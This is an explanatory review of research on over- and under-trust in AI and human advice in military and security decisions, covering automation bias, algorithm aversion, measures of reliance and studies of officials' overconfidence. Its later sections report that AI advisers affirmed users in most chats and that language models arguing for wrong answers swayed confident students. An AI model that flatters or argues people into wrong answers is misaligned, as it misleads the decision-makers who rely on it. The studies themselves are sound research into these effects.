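# Trust in AI and human advice in military and national security decisions

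## What does it mean to over-trust or under-trust advice?

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an identification, a target or a course of action to a human decision-maker. Armed forces and security agencies increasingly use such systems, and states such as the United States have policies meant to keep human judgment over the use of force. Over-trust means relying on advice more than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. Soldiers could make both mistakes with scouts and staff officers long before computers, so research on machine advice has to cover human advice as well.

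An officer at a screen might have ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belongs to her own side. She checks the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail, and answers that it is friendly. An algorithm or a human analyst on her team then advises her that it is hostile, and she may keep her answer or change it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave almost exactly this task to cadets at the US military academy at West Point and to members of the public.

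### The systems that give the advice

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on complex decision trees. Developers now train them on data instead, so that a system can pick out vehicles in a video feed or sort through intercepted speech. Some systems only process intelligence, but others nominate targets, so the officer is judging a proposal to destroy something or kill someone.

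The American Maven Smart System uses computer vision, other machine learning and data integration to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with twenty people, the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war, and US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Israel has used two systems in Gaza. Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to pose a threat, using signs such as messaging metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal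 action. Ukraine's Delta combines battlefield sensor data, lets units query it and makes recommendations. Most military systems of this kind, however, were still in research and development in 2026.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a newer kind of adviser. Vendors advertise them for writing briefings and reports and explaining a changing situation in prose, and the American software company Palantir advertises a plain-language query function in its MetaConstellation platform, though advertising is weak evidence of use in the field. Unlike a coloured box on a screen, a language model can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that conversation with a model swayed people much more than a hint alone did.

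### Names for the errors

Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of commission and errors of omission. The officer commits an error of commission if the aircraft is friendly and she changes her answer to "hostile" because the system recommends it. She commits an error of omission if a hostile aircraft crosses the screen and she does nothing because the system raises no alert. The aircraft experiment could only detect errors of commission, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct anything. It therefore has little bearing on the long stretches without an alert that make up much of surveillance work.

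Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it implies a known cause, that the operator leans too heavily on the machine. This steers organisations towards training and new procedures, although several different mechanisms can produce the same missed alarm. The objection is a good one, so it is safest to use the word to describe what people did without assuming why they did it.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is at least as accurate as the alternative. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), people often chose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm, especially after watching the algorithm perform, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Other researchers also use the term when the alternative is the person's own judgment, which can confuse distrust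 of the algorithm with confidence in one's first answer. Kahn and colleagues, for example, coded every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, and they concede that their measure cannot separate the two. An officer who would have rejected the same advice from a human analyst just as firmly is reluctant to change her mind whatever the source of the advice.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person. People with this preference can still give the algorithm's advice too little weight, so it does not follow that they are "overly trusting" of computers, which is how Jones and colleagues describe algorithm appreciation.

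### Machine against human, reliance against accuracy

Two questions are often confused because they sound alike. The first is whether people rely on machines more than on humans. An experimenter can answer it without knowing whether the advice was right, by giving people identical advice labelled as coming from a human or a machine and comparing their responses. The difference is the source effect. The second question is whether people rely on advice as much as its accuracy warrants. Answering it requires a record of when the advice was right and when it was wrong, but doesn't require a human adviser.

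Whether an officer trusts a system more than a human analyst is a separate question from whether she trusts either one too much or too little. Suppose the system and the analyst are equally accurate, and she ought to accept about 70 per cent of each one's recommendations. If she accepts 50 per cent of the system's and 35 per cent of the analyst's, she shows algorithm appreciation (a preference for the system's advice) but under-trusts both. If she accepts 90 per cent from each, she shows no preference but over-trusts both.

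Even a direct comparison of advisers can fail to isolate the effect of who gives the advice. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied on language models 83 per cent of the time and on human advisers 65 per cent of the time. But the human advisers were other participants who made their own case in conversation, so we can't separate the effect of the adviser's identity from that of the quality of the argument.

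The trust people report is different from how much they rely on advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. An officer may follow a system she distrusts because she has no time and no other source. She may also trust a system because it keeps agreeing with her, although their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

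People who say they trust an AI more are somewhat more likely to follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's trust scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation was 0.43, which leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that AI systems were bad at mathematics and often made things up, but they used them anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. In the aircraft study, cadets and civilians reported nearly the same trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the civilians changed their answers more often. Surveys of officers' confidence in AI are therefore poor evidence of what they would do with its advice.

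### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of decisions that a person changes after receiving advice. Studies use different denominators for it. Kahn and colleagues count all decisions that came with advice, including those where the advice agreed with the first answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only disagreements. If an officer receives advice on 100 aircraft, disagrees with it on 40 and changes 12 of those 40 answers, her rate is 12 per cent by the first method and 30 per cent by the second. The measure also requires a first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a procedure in which people decided before they saw the advice. An operational display may show its recommendation at once, which leaves no first answer to compare with the final decision.

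For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first estimates that a column has 20 vehicles, the system estimates 40 and she settles on 25, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she fully adopted the advice. The weight is negative if someone moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. As *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) points out, the ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. When the two are close, small changes in the final estimate can change the weight a lot. For example, a first estimate of 39, advice of 40 and a final estimate of 42 give a weight of 3.

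*Stuck on Suggestions* gives 0.5 as a generally rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice. That weight suits an adviser about as accurate as oneself, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a conversion that shows why. If people average two estimates according to their precision (the inverse of the variance of the errors), a weight of *w* implies that they regard the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 therefore implies equal precision, and the officer's weight of 0.25 implies that she regards the system as a third as precise as she is. If the system's errors are in fact typically half the size of hers, and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the system is four times as precise and its advice deserves a weight of 0.8.

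Identifying an aircraft is a yes-or-no matter, and there the basic tool is a table with four cells.

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (error of commission) | Correct rejection |

Only cases where the advice differs from the officer's initial judgment show whether she relies on it. If she had already called the aircraft hostile and the system then recommends "hostile", her final answer would match the advice even if she ignored it.

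The table still leaves a difficulty, because an officer can avoid wrong advice by rejecting everything. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, deal with it by borrowing from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes. The "signal" in this case is that the advice is right, whatever the aircraft may be. Let H be the share of right advice that the officer follows and F the share of wrong advice that she follows. Then

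d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and shares below one half come out negative. The value d′ measures discrimination, and it is 0 when someone follows right and wrong advice equally often. The value c measures general readiness to accept advice: positive for a person who tends to reject it, negative for one who tends to accept it.

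In an invented example, three officers each disagree with a system 400 times, and the system is right in half of those cases.

| Officer | Right advice followed (of 200) | Wrong advice followed (of 200) | Answers changed | Final answers right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 110 | 40 | 150 | 270 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Indiscriminate | 75 | 75 | 150 | 200 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Ready to accept | 160 | 90 | 250 | 270 | 0.97 | −0.36 |

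For the cautious officer, H is 0.55 and F is 0.20, so z(H) is about 0.13 and z(F) about −0.84. The indiscriminate officer has the same switching rate but is equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or wrong. The officer who is ready to accept gets exactly as many answers right as the cautious one, but accepts 90 pieces of wrong advice rather than 40. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns about cases like this last one, where equal accuracy hides a shift in how much evidence people demand.

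The cautious officer is mildly under-trusting, because the system is right in half of the disagreements and a neutral threshold would serve her best. If the system were right in three disagreements out of four, her habits would leave her with 61 per cent of the answers right, while accepting everything would give 75 per cent. Once the system is right in more than 64 per cent of disagreements, her review makes the outcome worse than accepting everything would. These sums treat all errors alike, but firing on a friendly aircraft is not the same as letting a hostile one pass, and a commander may have good reason to want caution when the advice is to shoot.

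The example of the invented officer is not exaggerated. Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 human judgments on civilian tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with an AI, they adopted its advice in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Those shares give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that these people were less discriminating and more cautious than the officer.

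Suppose the same officer receives the same advice from a human analyst, and again follows 55 per cent of it when it is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong. She still discards 45 of every 100 pieces of good advice, but there is no source effect. Someone who saw only her record with the machine might have called this algorithm aversion. Suppose instead that she follows 40 per cent of the analyst's advice when it is right and 11 per cent when it is wrong. Her discrimination is still about 0.97, and c rises to 0.74. She now shows algorithm appreciation but is still too sceptical of the machine.

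## How do decision-makers misjudge human advisers?

People usually take too little advice from other people. *Seeking advice*, a study of how people sample opinions, describes this as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. People give their own opinions more weight than equally good opinions from others, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

### The pull of one's own first opinion

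In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that students gave advice too little weight. Thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with their own guess and another student's, which a computer had picked at random, and gave a final answer. A small bonus for accurate final answers gave them a reason to use the advice well. On average, they moved about a quarter of the way towards the advice (a weight of 0.27). Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight would have been 0.44.

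The students had some idea of how much they knew. Those whose first guesses were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the others gave it 0.33. But the less accurate half missed the true date by 66 years on average, while the advisers missed by about 50. If both sets of errors were independent and unbiased, these students should have given the advice a weight of roughly 0.64, about twice what they gave it.

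The mistake did little harm in this task, because the students got most of the benefit of a second opinion just by considering it. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice more weight on every question would have cut the error by only another 3 to 6 per cent, a gain he could not distinguish from chance.

Decision-makers underweight advice more when they have more advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Two independent advisers who are each as good as the listener should get two-thirds of the weight between them, and eight should get eight-ninths. A commander's staff officers often read the same reports, so their opinions are not independent and should get less weight than that, but still more than a single colleague's opinion.

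*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice would be good. So people respond to signs of quality, but they give slightly less than half the weight even to an adviser who sounds better than average.

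According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. This would explain why students who knew more discounted advice more heavily, since they had more reasons to recall. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to a combination of confidence in one's first decision and low trust in the advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found that people still favoured their own judgment after being told how accurate they and their advisers were, so ignorance of the adviser's record does not fully explain discounting. The advisers in that study, however, were computer-generated.

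*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting, arguing that participants bring habits to experiments from a world in which trusting the wrong person can do far more harm than losing a bonus. That is a good reason to be wary of an informant who wants money or an ally with interests of its own, but a weaker reason to discount the advice of an analyst on one's own team.

### Confidence and agreement as signs of quality

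Decision-makers who cannot check an adviser's record have to rely on other signs, such as how confident the adviser sounds. Research that Zonca and colleagues review shows that people give more weight to advisers who sound surer. This is sensible if advisers are surer when they are right. For example, if an analyst says "90 per cent" about aircraft that nearly always turn out to be hostile and "60 per cent" about doubtful ones, her confidence helps the officer decide when to follow her advice.

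Confidence is a poor guide to which of two analysts to believe. One may say "90 per cent" and the other "60 per cent" on the same evidence simply because they differ in temperament. An officer who believes the first analyst because of the higher figure is mistaking confidence for competence. To avoid this, she has to remember how well each analyst's confidence has matched the results and apply that to the current case. Participants in an experiment by Zonca and colleagues did this inconsistently, even with advisers whose behaviour never changed.

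Decision-makers may also take agreement with their own views as a sign of good advice. People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias, and a mild form of it appears in Yaniv's later experiments with historical dates. He varied how far the advice lay from each student's first guess. The more knowledgeable students gave near advice a weight of 0.33, advice at a middling distance 0.27 and distant advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable students showed no clear pattern in that experiment. Yaniv's explanation, drawn from research on persuasion, is that people start to think of counterarguments or disparage the source as a message moves further from their own view.

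Some of this caution is reasonable, since a person who knows the period well should suspect a date that is 75 years out. In a further experiment, Yaniv therefore made half of the advice point towards the truth and half away from it. The more knowledgeable students gave more weight to the helpful advice, but that weight still fell from 0.33 when the advice was near their own estimate to 0.27 when it was distant. This is a problem because when a first opinion is badly wrong, good advice has to be far from it. Few people care much when the Suez Canal opened, so the experiments probably understate the effect on a commander who has already committed herself to a plan.

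### Judging the adviser by what happened

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked twenty students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The doctor had the same information in both versions, and the students knew all of it. Over seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

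This is outcome bias. People show it even though the participants whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count. The sample of twenty students was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the effect again with 692 people online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

One explanation Baron and Hershey offer is that judging decisions by their results is useful in ordinary life, and people also do it where it does not work. Another is that a patient's death during surgery draws attention to the argument against operating, which was just as strong beforehand. Results are evidence of how good a decision was when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A commander judging an intelligence analyst often does not know this. She makes a mistake if she does know what information the analyst had and still rates him lower for bad luck, or if she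 draws strong conclusions from one case.

The experiment was about people who made decisions, but the same reasoning applies to people who recommend them. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent confident in each judgment and is right 80 per cent of the time. Over ten independent judgments, he has an 89 per cent chance of being wrong at least once. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people formed an opinion of an adviser quickly, and its results suggest that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. Even an honest and skilled analyst is therefore likely to lose standing eventually, so machines are not the only advisers that lose trust quickly after an error.

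### How sure are security officials?

Findings from students guessing dates may not apply to a military headquarters. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly three-quarters of them serving military personnel. They were studying at military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States, which officers normally attend before or around promotion to senior rank. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, and the rest were forecasts. The surveys produced 63,130 estimates.

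When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. When they gave it a 10 per cent chance, it was true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, since 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

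Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" to everything earns 0.250. If an official says "90 per cent" about statements that are true 58 per cent of the time, the expected score is

0.58 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.42 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.346

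Answering "58 per cent" every time would have scored about 0.244, where lower is better. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores.

The officials who expressed more certainty also had worse Brier scores, which should worry anyone who treats confidence as a sign of competence. But the confident officials did not necessarily know less. The Brier score penalises unwarranted certainty, so if two officials have the same knowledge, the more overconfident one will score worse.

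Officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement Friedman put to them. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent, when they should have come to no more than 100. A commander who asks her staff only whether the enemy is preparing to attack may get a higher probability than one who asks what else the troop movements could mean.

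Before the survey, a random group of officials received about two minutes of training, in which they read that earlier officials had been overconfident and looked at a graph of the results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for untrained officials (lower is better). Friedman attributes 91 per cent of the improvement to lower certainty. The improvement is good for such brief training, but the trained group still did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

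These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. A survey that favours surprising facts would also make people look more overconfident than they are, though Friedman found much the same pattern in almost every subset of questions. More seriously, formal intelligence work can be underconfident. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were systematically underconfident. He advises officials to discount other people's certainty as well as their own. That makes sense for a colleague's snap judgment, but it would make the Canadian analysts' forecasts less accurate.

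### When listeners reward confidence

Friedman measured how officials judge statements, not how they weigh advice, but the same officials give and receive advice throughout their careers. An official who is too sure of her first opinion has little reason to move towards anyone else's, and she passes on her overconfidence when she advises others.

Decision-makers can make the problem worse by preferring advisers who sound certain. Two analysts might each be right 60 per cent of the time, but one claims 60 per cent confidence and the other claims 90 per cent. A commander who acts only on judgments of 80 per cent or more will always act on the second analyst's advice and never on the first's, and she will be wrong in 40 per cent of the cases where she acts. If she also promotes the analyst whose advice she uses, the others will learn to sound certain too, until she hears few cautious judgments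 and takes an honest "60 per cent" as a sign of incompetence.

Reliable records of experts' accuracy would break the cycle, but security organisations seldom keep them. Friedman reports that the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on the accuracy of its judgments, arguing that this could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group of officials in his study told him that feedback based on such data was new to them. Without it, experts can take credit for their successes and explain away their failures.

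No single experiment demonstrates the whole cycle in a security organisation, and outcome bias also works against it by leading decision-makers to punish analysts who were certain and wrong. Some scholars think that fear of such mistakes makes security professionals too cautious. Whether overconfidence or caution prevails probably depends on whether an organisation punishes hesitation or error more harshly. The Canadian forecasts show that overconfidence is not inevitable.

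### Advice to presidents

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues assembled records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They wanted to know whether hawkishness, a general readiness to favour force, affected the advice and the decisions.

The researchers could not give a questionnaire to 1,134 Cold War officials, many of them dead. Instead they used old surveys in which other members of the foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions on matters such as containing communism by force. They modeled how the answers varied with party, education, birth decade, military and diplomatic experience and a few other traits, then used the model to predict a hawkishness score for each official in the meetings. They also adjusted for Democrats and Republicans switching positions on foreign policy in the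 early Cold War. The score therefore estimates what someone with that background would tend to think. This method has the advantage of not inferring officials' hawkishness from the same advice that their hawkishness is supposed to explain.

In a sample of the meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions sought information or opinions from others. Hawkish advisers talked more about threats and violence, and dovish ones more about diplomacy. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th.

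Presidents also made more decisions that threatened or used force against adversaries, or were otherwise hostile to them, when hawkish advisers did more of the talking. The predicted number of such decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish set of advisers as with the most dovish. The president's own estimated hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions, but this result is weak because it is based on only eight presidents.

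A president who already wants to use force might invite hawkish advisers. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the subject of the meeting and comparing meetings under the same president. They also looked at the senior members of the National Security Council, whose offices entitle them to attend, and found that the United States entered more military disputes in months when those members were more hawkish. Selective invitations are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the advisers were still not assigned at random.

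Advisers from different departments also emphasise different things. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) studied what advisers told presidents in 61 Cold War crises and other occasions when the United States considered using force. State Department officials were 60 per cent more likely than others to emphasise an adversary's politics, such as divisions at home or willingness to keep fighting, while Defense Department officials concentrated on forces and weapons. State Department officials also used more words that express uncertainty. But they were not reliably more dovish than civilians at the Defense Department. The Defense civilians took the more aggressive position in 30 per cent of cases and State Department officials in 25 per cent, with no real difference in the rest.

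Schub's main explanation for the gap in expressed uncertainty is that politics is harder to observe than military forces. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country. A State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were uncertain. A president who mistook confidence for competence would have preferred the defence officials, although the State Department was answering a harder question. However, the average gap is small, at about six more uncertain words per thousand, and a word count cannot show whether presidents noticed it.

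The archives are good evidence of what advisers offered and what presidents then decided, but not of whether presidents trusted the advice too much or too little. The minutes rarely contain a president's opinion from before he heard the advice, and neither study scored whether the advice was right. Schub says he documents the information advisers provide, not how leaders use it. In 1964, before the United States intervened in Laos, Lyndon Johnson told his advisers that the mission should go ahead but that he had doubts about it. The record cannot show what he would have done if they had advised him differently.

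## Which of these biases also appear when the adviser is a machine?

Most of these biases also appear when the adviser is a machine: people still hold on to their own opinions, respond to confidence and like advisers who agree with them. Their reaction to errors varies more. Sometimes they lose more trust in a machine after a mistake than they would in a person, and sometimes they keep following it after it has been wrong four times in a row. The evidence in this section comes from civilian experiments, where a bad decision usually costs participants a small bonus or nothing.

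### Holding on to one's own opinion

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then guess again after seeing advice. Everyone saw the same number, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people.

Both groups therefore favoured their own guesses, but they discounted the machine's advice less. Converted into precision as before, the weights imply that they treated the algorithm as about four-fifths as precise as themselves and other people as less than half as precise. The advice was actually the average guess of several hundred earlier participants, and it was within a pound of the truth. It deserved much more weight than either group gave it, so even the best-known example of a preference for machine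 advice shows under-trust.

The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate instead of someone else's. It also weakened with expertise. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to a small group of US national security professionals, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. This fits the overconfidence that Friedman found among security officials.

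*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reviews the literature and concludes that recent evidence suggests people use advice from algorithms and chatbots about as much as advice from humans.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared AI and human advisers in live conversation. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT nearly one standard deviation higher than the human advisers for rationality and trustworthiness. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without a conversation, and these differences could be due to chance.

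One reason may be that the two kinds of adviser gave almost the same advice. When they suggested an amount, the machine's average was about £37 and the humans' about £36. Also, 36 per cent of the people with a human adviser did not believe they had talked to a human, though the donation results were the same among those who did. Because there is no correct amount to donate, the experiment cannot show whether anyone trusted the advice too much.

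People give up their opinions more readily when a machine argues with them than when it only displays an answer. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave each of 420 students AI advice on the question that student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent. The AI, a language model, always recommended the wrong answer. When the screen only displayed that answer, 17 per cent of students switched to it, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation of up to five minutes. Most decision-support systems are more like the display, so results from chatbots may exaggerate how readily an officer would abandon a firm opinion because of a label on a screen.

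### Confidence and agreement

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) reviews evidence that people are influenced by an AI's stated confidence and by their own confidence in their first decision. Even when the system gives a confidence figure, people still accept bad advice and reject good advice. They respond to human advisers in the same ways. However, none of the reviewed evidence compares an AI with a human who states the same confidence, so it is unclear whether an officer would believe "90 per cent" more readily from a system than from an analyst.

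A language model can also seem confident without stating a figure. In the chats that Maier and colleagues collected, the AI wrote 525 words on average and the human advisers wrote 65. The AI also shared more facts and gave reasons for its recommendations much more often. A detailed answer takes a person some effort to produce, so people may reasonably take it as a sign that a human adviser knows the subject, but a language model can produce one with almost no effort.

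Maier and colleagues provide better evidence about agreement. The more people felt that their adviser had agreed with and reassured them, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was. The correlation was −0.41 for one kind of adviser and −0.40 for the other, so people seem to reward agreement from machines and humans alike. But the machine affirmed what the person was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Neither often challenged the person outright. A commander who also likes agreement could therefore be more satisfied with her plan after consulting a chatbot than after talking to a colleague.

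Whether an AI adviser sounds human doesn't seem to matter much. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people diagnose patients from short descriptions and then listen to an AI's opinion in either a human-like or a machine-like voice. People became more confident when the AI agreed with them, but their confidence barely changed when it disagreed, and the voice made no difference. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2 per cent when it agreed. The researchers count both patterns as confirmation bias, but the gap in changed diagnoses is weak evidence of it because someone who has just heard agreement has no reason to change her mind.

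Agreement is most dangerous when the person and the machine make the same mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. A switching rate would not capture this effect, because nobody changes their answer.

People also have a practical reason to prefer advice that agrees with them, even though only advice that contradicts a decision can correct it. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that experts spend considerable time reconciling their judgment with an AI that contradicts it, and that some have stopped using AI advice as a result.

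### After a visible error

Dietvorst and colleagues' study is the standard evidence that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. In five experiments, people forecast things such as how well business students would do or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw how the algorithm had performed on earlier cases.

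Seeing the algorithm perform put people off using it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The algorithm was far from perfect, but the human forecasts had roughly 15 to 30 per cent more error in the student task and nearly twice as much in the airline task. Many people therefore gave up money to avoid using the algorithm.

Language models have produced a different pattern. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students discussed five questions with a model and learned the right answer after each conversation. For the first four questions, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When the always-right model disagreed with students, the share who accepted its answer rose from 80 per cent on the first question to 95 per cent on the fourth. For the always-wrong model, the share fell from 56 to 35 per cent, so students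 learned from its mistakes. But on the fifth question, which they were unsure about, 61 per cent still accepted the advice of a model that had been wrong on all four earlier questions.

In the second experiment, the students were not told the right answers. On the fifth question, 89 per cent followed the always-wrong model and 90 per cent followed the always-right one. In the third experiment, students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and the final question was one that students had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, 67 per cent followed the model with the good record and 21 per cent followed the one with the bad record. Without feedback, 38 per cent followed the model with the good record and 48 per cent followed the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

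Earlier research suggested that people can judge an adviser without being told the right answers. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's work on historical dates, participants could notice that a date was absurd or that the adviser had given a very wide range. Jones and colleagues suggest that a language model can cover an implausible answer with a fluent argument. Their questions also had only two possible answers, and it is harder to judge an adviser from a wrong choice between two options than from a date that is wrong by three centuries.

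Their fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers. People relied more on advisers with a perfect record than on those that were right half the time, and this difference was larger for the models. The result partly agrees with Dietvorst and colleagues, since trust depended more on the machine's record, but people also relied on the models more overall. People can start out trusting a machine more than a person and still lose more trust in it when it fails.

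### Why the classic experiments disagree

Dietvorst and colleagues seem to show that people dislike algorithms, and Logg and colleagues that people like them, but their experiments compared different things. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose between the algorithm and themselves, so what looked like aversion could have been overconfidence. Logg's participants all revised their own guesses, whether they were told the advice came from an algorithm or from people, so their confidence in themselves affected both groups equally.

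The way people had to respond could also change the result. Suppose someone shows algorithm appreciation by moving her estimate 45 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's but only 30 per cent of the way towards a person's. If she has to stake her bonus on either her own estimate or the algorithm's, as in Dietvorst's design, she may choose her own, because she gives it 55 per cent of the weight. She would then look averse to algorithms, although her opinion of them hasn't changed.

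Feedback probably explains more of the difference between the two papers' results than the comparison with one's own judgment does. Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm after seeing its results, and most of those who had not seen them were willing to use it. Logg's participants had no results to see. People may therefore be willing to rely on a machine until they discover that it makes mistakes, which would account for both findings. The comparison with one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the alternative was another person's forecasts.

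Castelo, Bos and Lehmann also found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks they saw as subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks they saw as objective. Their paper, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), covered over 1,400 people in online experiments and over 56,000 in field studies. The researchers could easily change how objective a task seemed, and people became more willing to use an algorithm when the same task seemed more objective.

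Another proposal is that people avoid algorithms when the stakes are high. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) infers this from the contrast between Dietvorst's student admissions task and Logg's predictions about popular songs. The airline task counts against this proposal, because people turned away from the algorithm even though little depends on how American states rank by passengers. Dietvorst's and Logg's papers also differ in many other ways, so comparing them is a poor test of the effect of stakes.

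Two recent meta-analyses cover far more studies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, that compared preferences for AI and for humans. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each situation for how capable AI seemed and how much the task needed to be tailored to an individual. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no tailoring, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred humans.

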